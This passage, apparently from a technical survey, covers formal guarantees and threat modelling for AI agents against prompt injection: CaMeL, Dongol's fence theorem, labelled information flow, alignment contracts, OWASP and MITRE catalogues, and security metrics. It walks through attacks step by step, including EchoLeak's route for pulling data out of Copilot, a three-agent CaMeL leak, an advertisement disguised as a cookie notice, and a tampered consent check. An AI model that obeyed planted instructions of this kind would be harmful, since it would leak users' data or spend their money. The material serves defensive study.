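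Measurements of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Tallam cites figures showing only a small drop. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task with CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence.

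Planning in advance is harder still when an agent works by looking at a screen, because the planner has to anticipate everything that might appear on it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made this work in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* by having the plan check the screen before each action and choose between prepared branches. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

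An attacker still couldn't add steps to these plans but could influence which branch the agent took. For example, an advertisement could imitate a cookie notice. The plan already told the agent to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. Tags and policies are less useful here because the same action, a click, can close a window or delete a file.

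### Dongol's fence theorem

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) replaces noninterference with a comparison between two agents. Both run the same plan, fixed in advance from the user's request, and send every tool call through the same monitor. The model may obey planted instructions in the agent under examination, but never does in the **reference agent**. The agent under examination is secure if an injection can make it reveal only what the reference agent could also be made to reveal.

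The **attacker** writes the untrusted content and chooses how the model responds to it. The parser function determines which texts the model treats as instructions and which tool call each one produces, and the oracle function determines when the model obeys. A tool call may include anything in the agent's memory, including secrets. The attacker sees the permitted calls to certain tools, such as emails sent to the attacker.

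Let $\text{leak}(r_1, r_2, \sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ mean that runs $r_1$ and $r_2$ involve the secrets $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, that the attacker supplies the same content in both, and that the attacker sees different results. An agent $O$ is relatively secure with respect to its reference agent $V$ if, for all runs $r_1, r_2$ of $O$ and all secrets $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$,

$$\text{leak}(r_1, r_2, \sigma_1, \sigma_2) \Rightarrow \exists\, v_1, v_2 \text{ of } V : \text{leak}(v_1, v_2, \sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

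Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches, but the attacker may send different text.

That last freedom allows intended disclosures. If an email contains the instruction "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys, the outsider learns nothing that a genuine meeting request wouldn't have revealed. If the assistant also sends a password reset code, which no message to the reference agent would have produced, the assistant is insecure. Unlike Siu and colleagues' four properties, this definition doesn't require anyone to identify which text acted as an instruction.

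The theorem concerns a monitor with a **fence**. The monitor keeps a set of tools that the agent may use, and removes a fixed subset $F$ from that set when the agent first reads untrusted content.

> **Fence theorem.** If no trusted input restores a tool in $F$, the agent is relatively secure for every plan, every oracle, and every parser whose instructions call only tools in $F$.

The proof matches each run of the agent with a run of the reference agent:

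1. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no planted instructions to obey, so both agents take the same steps.
2. At that read, the monitor removes the tools in $F$ for both agents.
3. Any later injected call asks for a tool in $F$. The monitor denies it, nothing else changes, and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent waits during this step.
4. Both agents take every other step from the same plan, and the monitor gives both the same answer.

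The two runs therefore have the same secrets, attacker text and visible results, so any leak in the real agent is also a leak in the reference agent.

Seven **assumptions** connect the theorem to a real system:

- *Trusted execution:* a trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change its steps.
- *Complete mediation:* the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which handles one request at a time.
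- *Mediated reads:* untrusted content enters the context only after the monitor allows the read.
- *Silent denials:* a denied request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- *Limited observation:* the attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
- *Fresh sessions:* a new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content.
- *Trusted channels:* the attacker can't write to sources that the design treats as trusted.

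The mathematical model adds further limits. Each injection is a single tool call, and the AI model obeys injected instructions on a schedule that doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. Tools don't return new data in response to a call, which excludes an attacker-run search engine. The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The basic theorem covers runs that end, and a version for endless runs also requires that the AI model doesn't obey injected instructions forever.

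Dongol checked the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Dongol wrote the roughly 31,600 lines of Isabelle code with help from Claude.

### Where to put a fence, and what it costs

A fence works well when an employee asks the office assistant to summarize the morning's mail. The software removes the email tool as soon as the assistant opens a stranger's message, and the summary doesn't need that tool.

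The same fence makes the renewal request fail, because the assistant has to send an email after reading the partner's price list. The theorem still holds, since the reference agent can't send the email either. It would also hold for a monitor that denied every call, so the company has to measure completed tasks separately.

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small example agents, and several of the results are relevant to the office assistant. A fence that comes after the first untrusted read leaves a gap in which the model can follow a planted instruction. Asking an employee to approve the use of the email tool isn't enough, because a planted instruction can use up the approval before the intended email goes out. Approving the exact recipient and text stops the leak, but an attacker who can measure timing might still learn whether a secret matches the approved message.

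The definition also separates enforceable cuts from probabilistic ones. Spotlighting adds marks to untrusted text, but Dongol's attacker can choose a parser that ignores them, so the agent leaks no matter which marks the developer uses. Spotlighting is secure only if we also assume that the model does not ignore the marks.

The basic definition of relative security can accept an agent that reveals more than it is meant to. Suppose the assistant is meant to tell callers only whether a number they supply matches a client's account number. If an injection makes it send the whole account number, it still meets the definition, because a caller could tell any two account numbers apart by asking the reference agent the right question. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rejects this case, and the fence theorem holds under it too.

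Removing a permission can also turn a secure agent into an insecure one. If the plan emails a value to the attacker, an injection that sends the same value through a web request adds no leak. Once the company revokes the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the value, so the web request becomes a leak. Cut sets don't have this problem, because deleting an edge from a graph never opens a path. A company should therefore recheck a proof of relative security after tightening permissions as well as after loosening them.

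### Labels and contracts

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of noninterference for a programming language called the LLMbda calculus. Every value and every conversation with the model carries a label that can mark it as untrusted, secret or both. If a program puts a stranger's email into a conversation, the model's replies become untrusted too. A program can start a separate conversation to keep untrusted data out of the main one, so developers can build a design like CaMeL's, though the language doesn't require it.

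The theorem has to allow for random outputs and for runs that never finish, for instance because a check blocks them. Take two starting points that look the same to an observer who can see only some labels. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ give the probabilities of each visible result, and let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the probabilities that the run doesn't finish. The theorem implies that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu_0(q) - \mu_1(q)| \le \frac{d_0 + d_1}{2}$$

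If both programs always finish, the visible results have exactly the same probabilities. For the office assistant, this means a stranger's email can't influence any value labelled trusted, except by stopping the run. A mail tool that accepts only trusted recipients would therefore be safe from a planted address.

Some tasks need an exception, so the language has a command, `endorse`, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that using it can't weaken the protection of secrets. They checked the proofs in Lean, another proof-checking program, and the theorems cover the interpreter that runs the agent.

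They also tested an agent written in this language on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs, while CaMeL completed 32 without policies and 18 with them. The comparison isn't quite even, because the new agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Across three models, the new agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, take a simpler approach, designed for agents that look for security flaws in websites. Such an agent needs to carry out attacks, but only on systems whose owner has agreed. The operator writes a contract, and a monitor allows an action only if

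1. its target is in scope;
2. the contract allows this kind of action;
3. the contract doesn't forbid it;
4. it stays within the budget, such as 10,000 web requests;
5. any declared disclosure goes to a permitted recipient.

For every finite sequence $P$ of actions that the agent proposes, the sequence $\text{Run}_C(P)$ that the monitor lets through satisfies the contract $C$:

$$\text{Run}_C(P) \models C$$

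The proof is by induction on the agent's actions. If everything so far satisfies the contract, that remains true after the next action, because a denied action changes nothing and an allowed action has passed all five checks. The result holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

It depends on the Effect Observability Assumption, which requires every relevant action to reach the monitor, correctly described, before it takes effect. David and colleagues also prove, under stated conditions, that no program can decide for every possible tool whether that tool will ever attempt a forbidden action. Tools that an agent acquires while working therefore need a sandbox that sends all their actions through the monitor.

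| | Dongol | Garby and colleagues | David and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Injections add no new leaks | Hidden inputs don't affect visible results | Every action satisfies the contract |
| What the definition examines | Pairs of runs, against a reference agent | Pairs of runs | One run at a time |
| Intended exceptions | Whatever the plan itself reveals | `endorse` | Whatever the contract permits |
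| Outside the proof | Unwanted actions that leak nothing | Bad decisions to endorse data | Information hidden in permitted messages |

Dongol's definition doesn't cover the false invoice because no secret leaves the company. A contract could stop it by forbidding email to that client during the task, and a label check could stop it if the invoice text came from an untrusted source.

### Do the proofs cover the right things?

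A proof about a model of an agent covers only the channels in that model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a channel that was not covered in a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, which also contained a planted instruction to email those details to an outside address.

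Neither the database agent nor the coordinating agent changed its plan. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

The repair sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the repaired version. The gap was rarely exploitable in that benchmark, but it still invalidated the guarantee for the whole system.

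Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. In one, a program reveals whether a bank balance exceeds a threshold by skipping an assignment. CaMeL marks a variable as private only when the program changes it under the influence of private data. When the balance is high, the program doesn't change the variable, so its value reveals the answer but isn't marked as private. In another, CaMeL retries a failed plan in a loop that this tracking doesn't cover. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

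Defenders of formal methods can reply that a proof makes its remaining assumptions explicit, so engineers know what to check. Dongol's list supports this well. The assumption of limited observation fails if showing a reply to the user loads a remote image, which is how the data left Copilot. The assumption of fresh sessions fails if the office assistant carries notes from one task to the next, and that of trusted channels fails if outsiders can add invitations to a calendar that the assistant treats as trusted. A company could check each assumption and add an edge to its threat graph wherever one might fail.

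The failure with three agents fits this reply too, because the coordinating agent mixed database text into the user's request, which CaMeL assumes is trustworthy. Still, that assumption was already explicit, and someone connecting the agents could easily have missed that it no longer held, so a list of assumptions protects a system only if somebody rechecks it after each change.

It is harder to check that a policy is correct, because a proof can't determine what the user would have wanted. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the task was to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the contents, as the task seemed to require, and paid. Without `endorse`, the software blocked the attack but also made legitimate payments from a file impossible. The proof was correct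 in both cases. Someone still has to decide whether a file's contents should determine who gets paid, and the company could have an employee confirm each new payee rather than leave that decision to the model.

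## Using the model in security reviews and tests

A threat graph is most useful before a company deploys an agent, while removing a tool or narrowing a permission is still easy. A review built around the graph has seven steps.

1. **List the tools and data.** The office assistant has the mailbox, the document index, its notes, the customer file and outgoing mail. The list should include access that nobody asked for, such as folders its account can open by default.
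2. **Mark the trust boundaries**, including the one around the notes.
3. **Name the adversaries and the security properties**, with what each adversary can write, read and know.
4. **Draw the paths**, working backwards from each harm and forwards from everything an attacker can write to.
5. **Choose the cuts.** Together they should block every path, and at least one on each path should hold even if the model obeys the attacker.
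6. **Write a test for each path.**
7. **Revise the graph** whenever somebody adds a tool or changes a permission.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give similar advice in a checklist for developers. They also recommend basing test targets on the worst possible outcomes. It makes sense to set them before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

For two of the office assistant's paths, the review might produce this table:

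| | Leaked customer records | False contract price |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An outsider who can send email | A partner firm that can upload documents |
| Property | No record leaves without an employee's authorization | Summaries give the price in the signed contract |
| Path | MAIL → CONTEXT → CALL → BROKER → SENT | DOC → INDEX → CONTEXT → summary |
| Preconditions | The assistant reads the email and can open the customer file | Nobody reviews uploads, and a search finds the document |
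| Cut | Software rejects customer records addressed to unapproved recipients | Software takes contract prices from the contract database, not from search results |
| Test | Plant an email asking for an invented customer's record, then ask for a summary of the mail | Upload a document with a wrong price to a copy of the index, then ask for the price |
| Passes if | The record never reaches the test mailbox | The summary gives the contract price |
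| Repeat after changes to | The model, mail rules or outgoing tools | The model, index or upload rights |

If the model ignores the planted email, the leak test passes without using the check on outgoing mail. The engineer therefore needs a second version that skips the model and passes the harmful email directly to the check. A third version should send a legitimate renewal letter, because a check that blocks every email would pass the first two tests.

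### What the catalogues contribute

Few reviewers could think of every attack themselves, so most start from a published list.

Microsoft's STRIDE has six categories of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The reviewer goes through a data-flow diagram and asks which categories apply to each part. For the assistant's notes, the reviewer would ask who could alter them and who could read them. STRIDE is useful because it makes the reviewer look at every part of the system. It has no category for a model that follows instructions in the text it reads, so *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds threats specific to agents, such as prompt injection.

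MAESTRO, a threat-modeling framework, divides a system with AI agents into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data up to the other agents and services around it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. The paper identifies 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol and rates eight of them as high risk in at least one deployment. Using the layers encourages a reviewer to look beyond the model, for example at whether a payment service keeps each customer's data separate.

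OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has two relevant lists. The one for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025), covers ten risks: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. It includes a real incident for most of them. The list could remind the office assistant's reviewers that a confident explanation might persuade an employee to approve a harmful email.

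The other list covers all applications built on language models, and OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August. Its contributors ranked the risks by comparing expert opinion with thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power than it needs.

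OWASP's category numbers have changed between editions. Excessive agency was sixth in 2025 and is now third, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's mapping of attacks to OWASP categories uses the 2025 numbers, so a company that copies "LLM06" from it into a new report would point readers to the wrong risk.

MITRE ATLAS records the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies and countermeasures. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it now has monthly releases and that a recent project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the grades, from lowest to highest, are "feasible" for a technique that has worked in research, "demonstrated"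 for one that has worked on a realistic system, and "realized" for one that has been used in a real attack. A reviewer can use the grades to decide which edges to test first.

### Lists and graphs

A graph contains only what the people who drew it included, whereas a catalogue draws on other people's experience, so reviewers can find attacks in it that they had never heard of. A catalogue also gives different companies a common name for each attack.

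But a catalogue isn't specific to one system, and it doesn't show which threats depend on each other. One of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations illustrates this well. A user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for at most $50. Three things then go wrong:

1. An earlier update has changed the instructions of the component that checks the user's consent, so it accepts a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify one.
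2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80.
3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and doesn't name who will be paid.

The user gets no warning and approves the higher limit, and the merchant charges $80 for the camera. These are three separate entries among the 48 threats, but the attack fails if any one is missing. A graph would join them with AND, and the company would see that repairing the consent check is enough to stop this attack.

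*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) similarly criticizes STRIDE and the OWASP list for language models because they don't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. It prefers MAESTRO, which divides a system into layers, but layers don't show the order of events either.

The two approaches work best together. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE matched incidents involving the agent framework OpenClaw to techniques in ATLAS, then drew the sequence of each attack. The drawings showed which techniques the attackers relied on repeatedly, which are good places for a defence.

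### EchoLeak, edge by edge

The attack on Microsoft's Copilot is called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Aim Labs found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on June 11. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

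*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot. The attacker had no account in the organization and couldn't query Copilot, but could email an employee.

| Edge | What made it possible | Would a review have drawn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger's email → context | Copilot retrieved outside mail alongside internal files; a classifier missed the instructions because they read like a normal request to a person | Yes |
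| Internal data → context | Copilot could read whatever the employee could | Yes |
| Context → answer with data in a link address | The model followed the planted instructions | Yes |
| Answer → image on the employee's screen | A filter removed outside links but overlooked another way of writing them | Probably |
| Image → web request | The chat program loaded images without a click | Yes, if the review covered the chat program |
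| Web request → attacker's server | The browser blocked unknown sites, but an approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside addresses | Perhaps not |

The right-hand column benefits from hindsight, since edges look obvious to anyone who knows the attack. But a reviewer who followed public reports could have drawn most of the path before Aim Labs found it. When the details came out, Willison (2025) wrote that the same pattern had already appeared in a dozen products, each of which combined private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

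Microsoft had evidently thought about several of these edges too, because it had put a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved sites along the path, so drawing the edges would have added little. Testing the system with each defence switched off in turn, or several at once, would have been more useful. With the classifier and the link filter both off, only the list of approved sites would have stopped the leak, and a tester would have had a good reason to ask what each approved site could do. Reviewers can build this question into a review by giving every approved destination its own node and asking where it can send data.

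A more reliable cut would have been to keep external email out of any task that uses internal files. Reddy and Gujral recommend this strict separation and mention that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. However, Copilot may then miss a client's email that the employee needs.

EchoLeak also shows why counting catalogue entries is a poor way to measure risk. Reddy and Gujral assign its steps to five categories in an earlier OWASP list for language models, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite it as an example of one risk, goal hijacking. Both choices are reasonable, but a company that counted categories could record either five problems or one, even though the attack is a single path in a graph.

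### Measuring the results

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose several metrics that a program can calculate from an agent's logs. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of test scenarios, both harmless and hostile, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions the agent carries out in them.

The **unsafe action rate** is the share of scenarios with at least one action that violates the policy:

$$\text{UAR} = \frac{\#\{s \in \mathcal{S} : s \text{ contains a violation}\}}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

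The **policy adherence rate** is the share of actions that comply with the policy:

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\#\{a \in \mathcal{A} : a \text{ complies}\}}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

The **out-of-role action rate** is the share of actions that the agent's contract $C$ doesn't allow. The contract lists the actions and parameters that belong to the agent's job:

$$\text{OORAR} = \frac{\#\{a \in \mathcal{A} : C \text{ does not allow } a\}}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

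The **time to contain** is the time from the start of an incident until an operator or an automatic switch stops it:

$$\text{TTC} = t_{\text{contain}} - t_{\text{start}}$$

Suppose the company runs the office assistant through 200 scenarios, in which it carries out 1,000 actions. Ten actions violate the policy, and they occur in eight scenarios. In eight of the ten, the assistant emails a customer record to the wrong person. In the other two it deletes a file. The contract lets it send email but not delete files. Then

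$$\text{UAR} = \frac{8}{200} = 4\%, \qquad \text{PAR} = \frac{990}{1000} = 99\%, \qquad \text{OORAR} = \frac{2}{1000} = 0.2\%$$

All three figures describe the same tests, but 99% adherence sounds much safer than violations in 4% of scenarios. An agent can also improve its adherence rate by taking more harmless steps, such as searching the index twice. The out-of-role rate doesn't count the leaks because sending email is part of the assistant's job. It would count them if the contract also listed the permitted recipients.

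The unsafe action rate depends on which scenarios the testers choose, since adding harmless ones would lower it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore suggest running a fixed number of trials, such as 100, for each kind of attack and reporting each kind's results separately.

These rates are also uncertain. With 8 violations in 200 independent scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%. If there are no violations in 100 independent trials, the true rate $p$ could still be as high as the value that satisfies

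$$(1 - p)^{100} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%$$

Showing that the violation rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent trials with no violations. Rewordings of one email are not independent, so a hundred of them would not count as a hundred trials. The result would also apply only to attacks like those tested.

Measuring time to contain requires its own exercises. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest deliberately starting a safe incident, such as an endless loop, and timing how long the automatic switch takes to stop it. They recommend reporting the slowest cases as well as the median. For the office assistant, this metric matters most for runaway costs and for instructions that spread through its notes. It is less useful for leaks of the customer file, because one email can send out the whole file before any alarm sounds.

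They propose three more metrics. Patch half-life is the time until half of the vulnerable deployments have a fix. Cost-exploit susceptibility is the expected amount of money an attacker can make the agent waste in a given period. The retrieval risk score is the average risk of the documents the agent has retrieved, weighted toward those it relies on most. A high score can trigger a request for human approval.

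None of these metrics measures finished work, so an assistant that refused every request would have an unsafe action rate of zero. *Ghost in the Context* (2026), which tests whether agents keep to their policies, addresses this by reporting both the rate of violations that agents carry out and how often the model picks the intended safe action. Refusals don't count toward the second figure.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also outline a test harness, a program that resets the agent, replays each scenario several times and records every tool call. They insist that the agent should never grade itself. The harness should base its verdicts on evidence such as network records and changed files, and people should check a sample of 10–20% of them. In tests of poisoned notes, the harness should clear the notes between trials but keep them between the sessions of one trial, because otherwise the test will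 miss attacks that take effect in a later session.

The metrics and the harness are still proposals. No published study appears to have applied them to a working agent, although *Ghost in the Context* measures something close to the unsafe action rate. So nobody knows what a normal score would be, or whether agents with better scores suffer fewer attacks.

### Does threat modelling find real flaws?

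*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the office assistant. They applied three methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system uses language models in three of its ten processes. They then compared the threats each method found with the then-current OWASP list for language models. Nine of the list's ten categories were relevant.

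| Method | Approach | Categories covered, of nine | Found prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIaaS framework | STRIDE applied to groups of assets | 3 | No |
| ADMIn | Lists of attacks on data, models and inputs | 4 | Yes |
| ThreatFinderAI | Software that builds attack graphs from public catalogues | 4 | Yes |

One method missed prompt injection, even though the system reads strangers' emails. None of the three found excessive agency, supply-chain flaws or improper handling of the model's output. Excessive agency matters a great deal for agents. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgment and real incidents agree most clearly.

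Seven members of the company's development team rated ThreatFinderAI highest, including for the effort it would take to use, but they had read a report on the results and hadn't used the methods. The study also covers only one system, which follows a largely fixed sequence of steps. In addition, finding a category of threat is easier than finding an exploitable flaw.

Aviv and colleagues checked their catalogue by comparing its coverage with that of STRIDE-GPT, an automated tool, and by asking eight experts to independently rate the severity of its threats. This design is sensible, but experts could agree on how bad a threat would be and still disagree about whether the attack is possible.

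No published study appears to have compared how many exploitable flaws reviewers find in AI agents using different threat-modelling methods, or tested whether two teams would draw the same graph for the same agent. The case for using threat graphs in reviews therefore rests mainly on argument and individual examples.

The evidence for ordinary software isn't strong either. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) notes that Microsoft had published no evidence for the effectiveness of the version of STRIDE that examines each element of a diagram. Another version examines each interaction between elements. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated an experiment comparing the two in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*. They explained that earlier results had been inconclusive and left practitioners with little basis for choosing a method. A later summary in *Usefulness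 of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports no significant difference between the two versions in how many threats teams found or how many were correct. It also mentions experiments in which people did better with attack trees than with another technique. That is mildly encouraging for threat graphs, which are closely related to attack trees, but those experiments didn't involve agents.

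Most studies judge a threat model by comparing it with one that an expert wrote, so they can't reveal a flaw that the expert also missed. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) instead uses applications with known flaws and checks whether the threat model points to them. The same approach could work for agents. Researchers could build several versions of the office assistant, each with a few working attack paths, and give these versions to teams using STRIDE, an OWASP list or a threat graph. They could then count the paths that each team found, the false alarms, and how often teams using the same method agreed.

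### When the agent changes

A common objection to reviews is that agents change too fast for them. A provider may update the model every few months, and developers can edit an agent's instructions or connect a new tool in minutes, so the graph may be out of date by the time a company approves it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running security tests automatically before every release. They suggest blocking any release that raises the unsafe action rate for any kind of attack by more than two percentage points.

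That rule needs more trials than they suggest. Suppose the true rate is 4% and the new release doesn't change it. With 100 trials before the release and 100 after, chance would break the rule about 18% of the time. If the company tested seven kinds of attack with the same rate, at least one would break it in about three releases out of four. Developers would soon ignore the alarm. With 1,000 trials each time, the false alarm rate for one kind of attack would be about 1%.

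Continuous testing also can't replace the graph, because each test covers a path that somebody has already drawn. After a developer adds the web request tool from the earlier example, every old test may still pass. The company needs to treat different changes differently:

- After a change to the model, it can rerun the existing tests, because the possible routes are the same and only the chance of success has changed.
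- After a change to a tool, a permission or a data source, it should redraw the affected part of the graph and write new tests.
- After a change to the agent's instructions, it should check whether any cut depends on them. In the camera example, an update that only changed instructions disabled the consent check.

Software can detect many of these changes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise recording a digital fingerprint of the instructions, policies and list of tools with each release. A program could then compare the fingerprints and require a new review when one changes. Aviv and colleagues go further with a scanner that identifies how a company has deployed the payment protocol and selects the checks that apply.

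Some changes happen outside the agent's own settings. Another team might give the partner firm access to the folder that holds the assistant's notes, and this would not change any fingerprint of the assistant. So the company still needs to repeat the inventory from time to time and ask the people who run the mail system, the index and the file server what has changed since the last one.
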